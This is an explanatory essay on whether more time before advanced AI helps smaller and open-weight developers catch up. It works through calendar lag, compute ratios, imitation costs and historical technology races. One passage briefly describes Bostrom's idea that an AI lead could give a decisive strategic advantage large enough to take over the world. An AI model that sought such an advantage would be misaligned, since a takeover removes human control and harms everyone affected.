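# How the Time Left Before Advanced AI Affects Catch-Up by Smaller Developers and Open-Source AI

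## What catching up means and why the arrival date might matter

A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) catches up when its models match the frontier, meaning the best models that exist at the time. A handful of companies with very large amounts of computing power develop the frontier models, and others trail them by months or more. Many of the trailing developers publish their models for anyone to download, so people who could never afford to train such a model can still run one.

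Advanced AI means systems well beyond today's, such as AI that can do most AI research itself. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. A later date would give developers who are behind more time to catch up, but it would give the leaders the same extra time, so whether a delay helps those behind depends on what happens during it.

### Leaders and followers at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead AI development. All three released flagship models in November 2026: TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Which is best depends on the test. Fable 5.2 overtook Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Parekh (2026),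 in *AI*, puts the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI level at about 174 on another combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* to lead Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of multistep professional work. The order among the three matters little here, because a follower that matched any of them would have caught up.

Followers include Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China and Mistral AI in France. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model in late November, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

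These developers are small mainly in computing power. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5 in 2025, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many, for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Staff numbers differ too. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Small developers can still build large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, of July 2026, is enormous. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) recounts that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

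### Small, open and Chinese developers

Small, Chinese and open developers are three different groups, though they are easy to confuse because Moonshot and DeepSeek each belong to all three. The differences affect what we can conclude from any measurement of catch-up.

Openness concerns what a developer publishes. Training a model produces billions of numerical values, its weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. The article *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* sorts models by how much their makers release:

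- A closed model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet.
- An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss, comes as a download of the weights, usually without the training data or the code.
- An open-source model, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2, comes with the weights, the data, the training code and the methods of evaluation.

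A company with an open-weight model can run it on its own machines and adapt it to its own work, and nobody else can switch it off. But the company cannot rebuild the model or see what went into it. The difference between open-weight and open-source matters even more to a rival developer, because only an open-source release includes the recipe for building the model. Most of the major open releases of the past year are open-weight, so claims about how well "open-source AI" keeps up are usually claims about open-weight models.

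Developers also decide model by model whether to publish weights. Meta, for years the company most closely associated with open weights, released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Alibaba said in August that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then released Qwen4-Max three months later without saying whether its weights would be open, as the Korean news site OhmyNews reported in *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Alibaba is a large Chinese company that is not consistently open, while Amazon, an American company and one of the largest in the world, does publish weights. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model at the start of December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Ergo 177 days behind the frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which comes from a far less wealthy company, 93 days behind.

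The lag of open-weight models can change without small developers gaining or losing ground. If Google published the weights of Gemini 4 Carbon tomorrow, the measured lag would shrink at once, but no small developer would have caught up. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, the lag could grow even though Moonshot had lost no ground. The lag of the best open-weight model is also a poor guide to the position of the ordinary small developer. The best open-weight models trailed by about four months in early 2026, but Mistral Medium 3.5, released that April, scored 142.5 in the table that accompanies Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier's pace, about the same as the 142.7 that OpenAI's o1 had scored sixteen months earlier.

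Unlike Mistral, Chinese developers face US restrictions on access to advanced chips, so a decision in Washington can change how far they lag. Their open-weight models can become widely used because they are free to download. Qian argues that American debate confuses this wide use with capability at the frontier, where on general benchmarks China is consistently months behind.

### Calendar lag and capability gap

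How far a follower is behind a leader can be measured in time or in ability. The calendar lag is the number of months the follower takes to reach a level after the leader has reached it. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on the same date.

Suppose two hypothetical developers follow the same rising curve, with the follower four months behind. The leader gains one point a month during the first year and two points a month from the start of the second year. The follower speeds up in the same way four months later.

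| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 1 | 100 | 96 | 4 points | 4 months |
| 1 January, year 2 | 112 | 108 | 4 points | 4 months |
| 1 March, year 2 | 116 | 110 | 6 points | 4 months |
| 1 May, year 2 | 120 | 112 | 8 points | 4 months |
| 1 January, year 3 | 136 | 128 | 8 points | 4 months |

The gap has doubled and the follower has not lost a day. On any date its score is the leader's score of four months earlier, so the gap is whatever the leader gained in those four months:

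capability gap = calendar lag × average pace of progress over the length of the lag

Readers can correctly conclude from the table that the follower is falling behind if they compare scores, or that it is holding its place if they compare dates.

Real measurements fit the formula only roughly. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, four months of progress would be a little under 5 points, but Epoch AI reports a gap of 8 points alongside its four-month lag. The difference probably arises partly because the frontier rose faster in early 2026 and partly because real developers improve in jumps. For example, DeepSeek's R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with an ECI score of 139.7. OpenAI had jumped from 136.6 in September 2024 to 142.7 with o1 on 17 December, so the first model to score at least as high as R1 was only 34 days older.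 But the gap between the two models was 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the usual pace.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Raschka uses an index from Artificial Analysis and finds that the same R1 model trailed by 130 days. *How far behind are open models?* gets the same lag, 4.3 months, by comparing R1 with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that scores below R1 on the ECI. That analysis also raises a problem for judging whether lags are growing or shrinking, because it is unclear whether the 4.3 months describe the lag in September 2024, when the leader reached that level of performance, or in January 2025, when the follower did.

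A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. All these figures concern the released frontier, meaning models that the public can use. Raschka notes that leaders may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Parekh describes an OpenAI chart on which an unreleased model already predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

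### The constant-lag argument

In this debate, a timeline is the time from now until AI first reaches some stated level. If a leader reaches that level on date *T*, a follower on the same curve with a calendar lag of *L* reaches it at *T* + *L*. With a four-month lag, the follower arrives in May 2027 if the leader arrives in January 2027, and in May 2045 if the leader arrives in January 2045. The later date gives the follower eighteen more years to work, but it still arrives four months after the leader.

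Extra time before advanced AI arrives does not by itself help followers catch up, because the threshold that matters is one that leaders have yet to reach, and leaders keep moving towards it while followers do. Followers will certainly pass the frontier of 2026, but with a four-month lag they will do so in the spring of 2027 whatever the timeline for advanced AI. The arrival date makes a difference only if something else changes with it, and there are three candidates for what that could be.

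**The lag itself may change over the years.** The follower then arrives at *T* plus the lag at that time, and small yearly changes compound. If a four-month lag shrank by a tenth every year, it would be about eighteen days after eighteen years. If it grew by a tenth every year, it would be about twenty-two months. The lag may also change in the short run. In September 2026, Mozilla put the Chinese developers' lag at three to six months for open-weight models. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the lag might grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a better one. Nine months is an estimate of what could happen, but it shows how quickly policy might change *L*.

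**Reaching the threshold may change the pace of progress.** The usual reason to expect this is that AI able to do AI research would help develop better AI faster. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate, or, if AI begins to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically. Takeoff speed is how fast capabilities grow once AI systems can do most AI research. It is separate from the timeline, since advanced AI could arrive in 2028 and improve slowly afterwards, or arrive in 2045 and improve very fast.

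Takeoff speed determines how large a capability gap each month of lag produces. At 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of a little under 5 points. If the pace rose fivefold, an illustrative figure, the same lag would be a gap of about 23 points, roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, which were released a year and a half apart, in June 2024 and December 2025. On this account, *T* is the date when a short lag starts to produce a large gap, and a later *T* gives followers more years in which the gap stays small.

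The gap between leader and follower when advanced AI arrives also depends on how fast the leader was improving beforehand. Suppose advanced AI lies 60 points above today's frontier on some capability scale. A leader that covers this distance evenly in three years gains 20 points a year, so it arrives nearly 7 points ahead of a follower that trails by four months. A leader that takes twenty years gains 3 points a year and arrives 1 point ahead. A long timeline can therefore mean a narrow gap on arrival, but only if progress is slow throughout. If capabilities stayed flat for nineteen years and then rose sharply, the gap would be as wide as on a short timeline, or wider.

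**Both sides may build up advantages before advanced AI arrives.** Leaders can accumulate revenue, chips and customers. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. The open side can accumulate shared software, published methods, and organisations that know how to run and adapt downloaded models. Some of these advantages would change the lag, but they can also matter if the lag stays the same. A hospital network with eighteen years' experience of running open-weight models would get more out of an advanced one on the day it could download it, even if that day still came four months after the leader's launch. Advantages also go out of date, so extra years increase them only while the gains exceed the losses.

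### Three views of what the extra years do

On the first view, followers' lag shrinks over time because methods spread, computing power gets cheaper and the returns to greater scale diminish. The later advanced AI arrives, the more developers would be close to the frontier.

Another view is that followers stay a fixed distance behind because they learn from what leaders did some months ago while leaders move on. The order of arrival would then be much the same whether advanced AI is developed in 2027 or 2045.

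The third view is that early leads compound. A developer with better models gets more money, chips and help with research, and uses them to build still better models, so each added year leaves followers further behind.

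## The view that time favours followers

Some people expect followers in advanced AI to catch up with leaders in the long run and are unsure only about the speed. They reason that once someone has shown that a technology works, rivals can invest in it, copy it and hire people who understand it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes this as one of two main positions on advanced AI.

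People who think time favours followers argue that copying costs less than inventing, knowledge leaks out, equipment gets cheaper, and a long race gives the leader more chances to make a serious mistake.

### Copying and leaks

In 1981, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published the first systematic measurement of imitation costs. They asked major American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery about 48 new products. According to Mansfield's later account in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, imitating a product cost on average 65% as much as developing the original and took 70% as long. The costs cover everything from applied research to building the plant and starting to sell, including any work to get around a patent.

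Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent disclosed, gained from making related products.

Patents gave limited protection. Mansfield (1984) reports in *R&D and Innovation* that rivals imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. They thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

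Rivals also learn about a project long before they can buy the product. Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms and found that within 12 to 18 months, rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

These figures can produce very different lags. Suppose a product takes its inventor five years and an imitator 70% as long, or three and a half years. If the imitator starts 15 months after the inventor does, it finishes three months before the inventor. If it waits for the product to go on sale and then needs a year to learn how it works, it finishes four and a half years after the inventor does. The first case is too generous to the imitator, because much of the saving comes from having a finished product to copy. Still, a follower's lag can depend more on when it starts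 than on how fast it copies.

In early 2026 the best open-weight models lagged by four months, well under the year that industrial details took to leak in Mansfield's survey. Either AI methods spread much faster than industrial secrets did in the 1980s, or followers work out many of them independently.

### Cheaper equipment and more chances to stumble

The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability has fallen quickly. Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts the cost of training GPT-4, released in 2023, at $60 million to $100 million. It gives a reported cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, a stronger model released less than two years later.

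The cost of reaching the frontier, by contrast, has risen. Grogan estimates that GPT-3 cost $4 million to $5 million in 2020 and that GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million in 2025. Extra years will therefore make today's best models affordable to almost any developer, but the best models of 2045 may still be unaffordable in 2045. That depends partly on whether the returns to more computing power diminish.

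A long race also gives the leader more time to choose the wrong method, lose key staff or run out of money. For illustration, if the leader had a 5% chance each year of losing its place, the chance would be about 10% over two years and 64% over twenty. But the new leader would most likely be another large company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close together that a mistake by one would probably put another in front, and a small developer would gain only if all three made mistakes.

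Older industries give mixed evidence on whether innovation weakens large firms. Mansfield studied more than 65 innovations in chemicals, petroleum, steel and drugs over half a century. Fewer than half of the new products increased the market share of the four largest firms. But in chemicals and petroleum, most new production processes raised the minimum size of an efficient plant. Frontier AI looks more like those processes than the new products, as long as better models need bigger computing clusters.

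### How technologies have spread between countries

The longest record of catching up comes from countries adopting technologies invented elsewhere. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. In a 2008 draft of the paper, which put the average at 47 years, steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later.

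Countries also converge in how much they use a technology once it has spread. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito estimate that these gaps close by an average of 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

This is good evidence that technologies spread given decades, but weaker evidence that followers improve their position as the decades pass. Japan's position did improve. It adopted steamships about as late as Latin American countries did, but took up the technologies of the twentieth century about as quickly as the United States. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan made a similar change after 1950. Latin American countries' position worsened. They adopted technologies invented before 1950 sooner than the average country, but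 later ones more slowly. All these countries had the same number of years, so something besides time must explain the difference.

Comin and Hobijn's model for estimating the lags leads to the same conclusion. In it, a method becomes cheaper to adopt as it falls further behind the world frontier, and each country waits until adoption is worth the cost. When the economy grows steadily, the length of the wait stays the same. A country shortens it by lowering its barriers to adoption, not by having more time.

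Adopting a technology is also much easier than developing one. A country counts as an adopter of the personal computer if people there use computers, even if it imports all of them. The evidence is therefore mainly about how soon people outside the leading companies will be able to use advanced AI.

A country can start using a technology early and still use it little. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the record to 31 technologies, including solar power and mobile networks. The average adoption lag ranged from 117 years for mechanised spindles, invented in 1779, to two years for 4G. But developing economies used the technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies did. Among technologies invented before 1990, this gap was wider for newer ones. Mobile networks were an exception, and developing economies used 4G more intensively than advanced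 economies did. Open-weight models might spread like mobile networks because anyone can download them, but running them at scale takes a lot of hardware.

### Bostrom's technology races

Races to build the same weapon or spacecraft are closer to the competition between AI developers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six such races from the twentieth century in *Superintelligence* (2014). The gaps between the first country and the second are approximate.

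| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
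| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Some of the gaps depend on what counts as success. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and counting that test would cut the second gap to nine months. The first American in space did not go into orbit, and counting only orbital flights would lengthen the fourth gap from one month to ten.

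In every race in the table, the second country followed the first within about five years, which could encourage someone who thinks time favours followers. Bostrom drew the opposite lesson, arguing that a lead of months could be enough for what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for its holder to take over the world. A rival four months behind would arrive too late to compete if an AI system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, but even a rival five years behind would have time to respond if the same change took decades.

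The fission bomb shows that a lead has to be usable as well as long. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. The early American arsenal was small, and American bombers were slow. An AI developer with a four-month lead would likewise need to turn better models into a lasting advantage within four months.

The table is less encouraging for small developers than it looks, because the same two superpowers always came first and second. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France fifteen years after and China nineteen. China first launched a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. In resources, at least, Moonshot and Mistral are more like these later entrants than like the Soviet Union of 1949.

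### Foundation models as a commodity

The present-day version of the view is that foundation models are becoming a commodity, a good that buyers can get from many suppliers and choose mainly on price. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Grogan states the view strongly: "pre-training large language models at scale is not a durable competitive moat". Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and a moat is anything that keeps competitors out.

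Grogan argues that leaders have little in pre-training that others lack. Most of the training text comes from the public internet. DeepSeek cut its costs with techniques that it and others had published, such as a design that uses only 37 billion of a model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. He also thinks that much of a model's ability now comes from later stages of training, from reasoning longer before it answers, and from the software around it. His main example is GPT-5, which used less computing power in pre-training than GPT-4.5 but was the better model.

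His cost comparison is less convincing. Grogan compares R1's reported cost of under $6 million with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that frontier training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. But R1 roughly matched a model from 2024, while Amodei's forecast concerned later, more capable ones. DeepSeek's published cost for the model R1 was built on also leaves out earlier research and experiments, which Mansfield's measure of imitation cost would include. R1 was cheap, but these numbers are not enough to work out what fraction of the leader's full cost DeepSeek paid.

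Grogan also claimed in March 2026 that open models had caught up with the frontier, but R1 scored below o1 on the ECI, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still well behind Claude Fable 5.2 that November. Some people claim that catch-up times are halving. This can be checked against the lags measured since 2022.

Grogan's claim that open models match commercial ones for most tasks is more convincing. A company that wants to sort invoices gains little from a model that can also prove theorems, so once several models can sort invoices well, it will buy the cheapest. Markets for ordinary uses can therefore become commodity markets while the most advanced models stay well ahead. This would help businesses that build on open models, but it would not bring a small developer any closer to being among the first to have AI that can do most AI research.

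Low prices could still help followers indirectly. If leaders earned little from anything but their newest models, they would have less money for the next generation, which might slow them down over a long timeline. Grogan allows one exception that favours leaders, which is the private data companies collect by adapting and running models for customers. A company with many customers would collect more of it each year.

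### How far the older cases resemble AI

Mansfield studied major firms, so the imitators in his sample could usually afford to copy. The best-known small AI developers have far less to spend than the leaders. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a model over one year, and a follower can copy it for 65% of that cost but has only $10 million a year to spend. The copy would take six and a half years. To finish within a year, the follower would have to copy the model for a tenth of the original cost. Mansfield also found that large firms tend to adopt innovations sooner than small ones, and that firms and countries that do more of their own research are quicker to take up other people's research.

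AI followers are doing much better than this arithmetic suggests. The best open-weight models stayed within months of the frontier even though Moonshot had far less computing power than OpenAI. Copying must be far cheaper in AI than in Mansfield's industries, or followers must have found more efficient methods of their own. Either explanation would be stronger evidence that leads erode than the 1981 figures are. But neither advantage has to last, since leaders can try to make their models harder to copy and efficient methods can spread to leaders too.

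A bigger difference is that Mansfield's imitators copied products that stayed the same, whereas AI leaders keep releasing better models. If a leader brings out a new model every twelve months and a follower copies each one in 70% of that time, or about eight and a half months, the follower draws level with the latest release for three and a half months and then falls behind again. After twenty years its lag is still eight and a half months. To overtake the leader, it would have to start on the next model before there was anything to copy, and it would then lose the advantage of copying. Fast imitation can keep a follower close indefinitely, but the lag shrinks only if imitation keeps getting faster relative to invention.

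The historical averages also leave out many failures. Mansfield's sample included 14 products that nobody had yet imitated, and the innovating firms estimated what imitating them would cost. Fink and colleagues, however, deliberately studied technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries. Comin and Hobijn obtained usable estimates for 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, and they suspect that leaving out the rest makes lags in poor countries look too short.

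A table of races has the same weakness, because it can show a gap only where a second competitor also reached the goal. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 and stopped in 1972. The Soviet Union abandoned its attempt, and more than half a century later no other country has landed people there, even though the goal is the same and rockets and computers have improved enormously.

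## The view that followers stay a fixed distance behind

People who expect the distance to stay the same usually cite computing power, or compute. Better models have mostly come from larger training runs, and leaders can afford larger runs than followers. A follower that doubles its compute every few months improves quickly, but it stays just as far behind a leader that does the same.

### The tenfold gap

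Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this case. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The Chinese figures come from documents the two companies had to publish when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. Epoch AI took Anthropic's figures from press reports, so they are less certain. The table shows spending in millions of dollars, with an annual rate that assumes steady spending through the year.

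| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving customers | Total, annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 6,800 |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 240 |
| Zhipu AI | January to June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 384 |

On these figures, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But they are separate companies, and Anthropic spent about 18 times as much as Zhipu and 28 times as much as MiniMax. Counting only research and training, the ratios were about 11 and 22, respectively. Tenfold is therefore a cautious round estimate of the spending gap for developers of this size.

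Spending has since risen steeply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) reports that Moonshot's funding round that summer raised $3.5 billion. That would have paid Anthropic's bill for about a month.

A follower can make up for less compute by using it more efficiently, but only if the leader gains less from the same improvement. If both double their efficiency, a leader with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. Epoch AI guesses that training on the outputs of leaders' models shrinks the gap severalfold but doesn't close it. To overtake the leaders, a follower would have to invent better methods faster than they do.

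Poorer laboratories could plausibly do this, because scarcity pushes them to economise and a failed gamble costs them less than it would cost a company whose training runs are many times larger. DeepSeek has invented several methods for saving compute. But testing new ideas also takes compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went on the final training runs of released models. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

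Epoch AI adds that Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is weaker evidence than the cost of experiments. OpenAI could raise money for so much compute partly because of its earlier inventions, so its record does not show that the compute came first.

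### The "secret sauce" study

If leaders owed their position to private methods, followers could catch up by discovering those methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of such methods from the effect of compute. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight, with the compute used to train each one and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

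logit(score) = constant + *b* × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The logit of a score *y* is ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), which accounts for scores flattening out as they approach 100%. The period effect measures progress that all developers shared, and the developer effect is the secret sauce. The remainder covers what was specific to a single model. The estimate of *b* was 0.79, so a model that scored 80% would have scored about 65% with a tenth of the compute, other things being equal.

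Any effect in the equation can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. The period effect for late 2024 was 0.692. Dividing by *b* gives 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is about 7.5. So a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score.

Developers differed by more than that. The most efficient needed up to 61 times less compute than the baseline group of small developers, and DeepSeek needed 2.3 times less. All ten major developers were more efficient than the small ones in the estimates, although those for OpenAI and Anthropic were too imprecise to rule out no difference. Efficiency also differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same company.

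At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. By their figures, training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first year of their data, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last period. A 7.5-fold efficiency gain is small by comparison. They conclude that developers without access to growing amounts of compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

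The 5,000-fold figure is doubtful at both ends. Llama 2 was not at the frontier, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Meta released Llama 2. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. It is eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's estimates. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model, and compute still contributed about twice as much as shared progress. But their compute figure for V3 is about sixteen times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. They probably counted all the model's parameters, not just the small share active for any piece of text. With Epoch AI's figure, compute grew only about fivefold between Llama 2 and V3, which would explain less than a third of the improvement at Mertens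 and colleagues' value of *b*. DeepSeek would also look far more efficient than they estimate. Compute clearly matters a great deal at the frontier, but an estimate of 80% to 90% is probably too high.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the data do not record the compute a model uses while answering. Including the ten excluded models made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues used one main test and checked the results on a second test, in mathematics, where the shared efficiency gain was 11-fold.

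### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

Some simple arithmetic connects the compute gap to the calendar lag. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods and data. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much of it as the follower, and both grow *G*-fold a year. After *L* years the follower's effective compute is *G* to the power *L* times what it was. The follower reaches the leader's starting level when that factor equals *R*, so

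*L* = ln *R* / ln *G*

If the gap is tenfold, training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold a year, then *G* is 15 and the lag is 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If efficiency grew sixfold instead, *G* would be 30 and the lag would be about 8 months. This arithmetic is illustrative, since it assumes that capability depends only on effective compute.

The best open-weight models lagged by only about four months in early 2026. With *G* at 15, four months corresponds to an effective ratio of about 2.5. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have had to get about four times as much out of each unit. Copying or better methods could explain this, or the true compute gap could have been smaller than tenfold.

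The reliability of these results depends on the growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a margin of error of only fourfold to sixfold. Efficiency is much harder to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it improves threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a range of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold for that estimate. An older estimate, based on training, is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold a year. The 7.5-fold gain in the secret sauce study works out at about 3.5-fold a year, although almost all of it came before mid-2024.

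Other estimates are far higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and gets a median of about tenfold a year, but the comparisons range from 2-fold to 400-fold and the paper calls the method unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. The table shows what each rate would imply if training compute grew fivefold a year.

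| Efficiency growth per year | *G* | Lag with a tenfold gap | Effective ratio at a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 12 months | 2.2 |
| 3-fold | 15 | 10 months | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | 30 | 8 months | 3.1 |
| 10-fold | 50 | 7 months | 3.7 |
| 60-fold | 300 | 5 months | 6.7 |

MIRI's 60-fold figure probably includes the advantage that the calculation is meant to isolate. It measures how quickly developers find ways to reach, with fewer resources, levels that others have already reached, and followers do much of this work, often by copying. Taken at face value, the figure would make a tenfold gap amount to only five months and leave little for copying to explain. With the more usual range of twofold to sixfold, copying and other follower advantages would account for a factor of about three to five.

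The formula also assumes that better methods help leaders and followers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. One earlier estimate put a decade of efficiency progress at 22,000-fold, but the gain for very small models may have been only 20-fold. The difference in gains would be much smaller between two developers whose training compute differs by a factor of ten, but it would favour the leader.

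### Why extra years would not close the gap

The formula does not contain a date, so if *R* and *G* stay the same, extra years alone close nothing.

Slower progress would not help followers either. If spending on training runs stopped growing, training compute would rise only as fast as chips became cheaper, which Epoch AI puts at 1.49-fold a year. With threefold efficiency growth, *G* would fall to about 4.5, and a tenfold gap would mean a lag of 18 months instead of 10. The follower would still have a tenth of the leader's effective compute, so its models would be behind by the same amount on any given date. Slower progress would narrow the capability gap if the lag stayed at four months, but on this view the lag would lengthen and cancel the benefit.

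The record fits a constant ratio fairly well. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. The evidence is thin because it mostly covers individual training runs, where the gap has grown somewhat, rather than whole budgets.

However, compute alone does not determine which developers lead, even though a developer may need a lot of it to stay close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory had about 1.0 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, although the margins of error are wide. Of the two, only Anthropic is one of the three leaders.

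### What could change the ratio

A strong objection to the fixed-distance view is that *R* need not stay constant, and it may be rising now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If a follower started a factor of ten behind, its compute grew only as fast as the world total, and everyone's efficiency tripled each year, its lag would grow from about 13 months to about 20 over five years.

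That difference in growth rates cannot last indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At these rates, a 20% share would grow to about 80% within five years. Their compute could then grow little faster than chip production, but by that time everyone else would have only the remaining fifth.

For Chinese developers, the ratio also depends on American export controls. Nvidia cannot legally sell its most capable AI chips in China, which leaves Huawei as one of the main suppliers, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* explains. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, their combined computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory,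 which supplies data quickly enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

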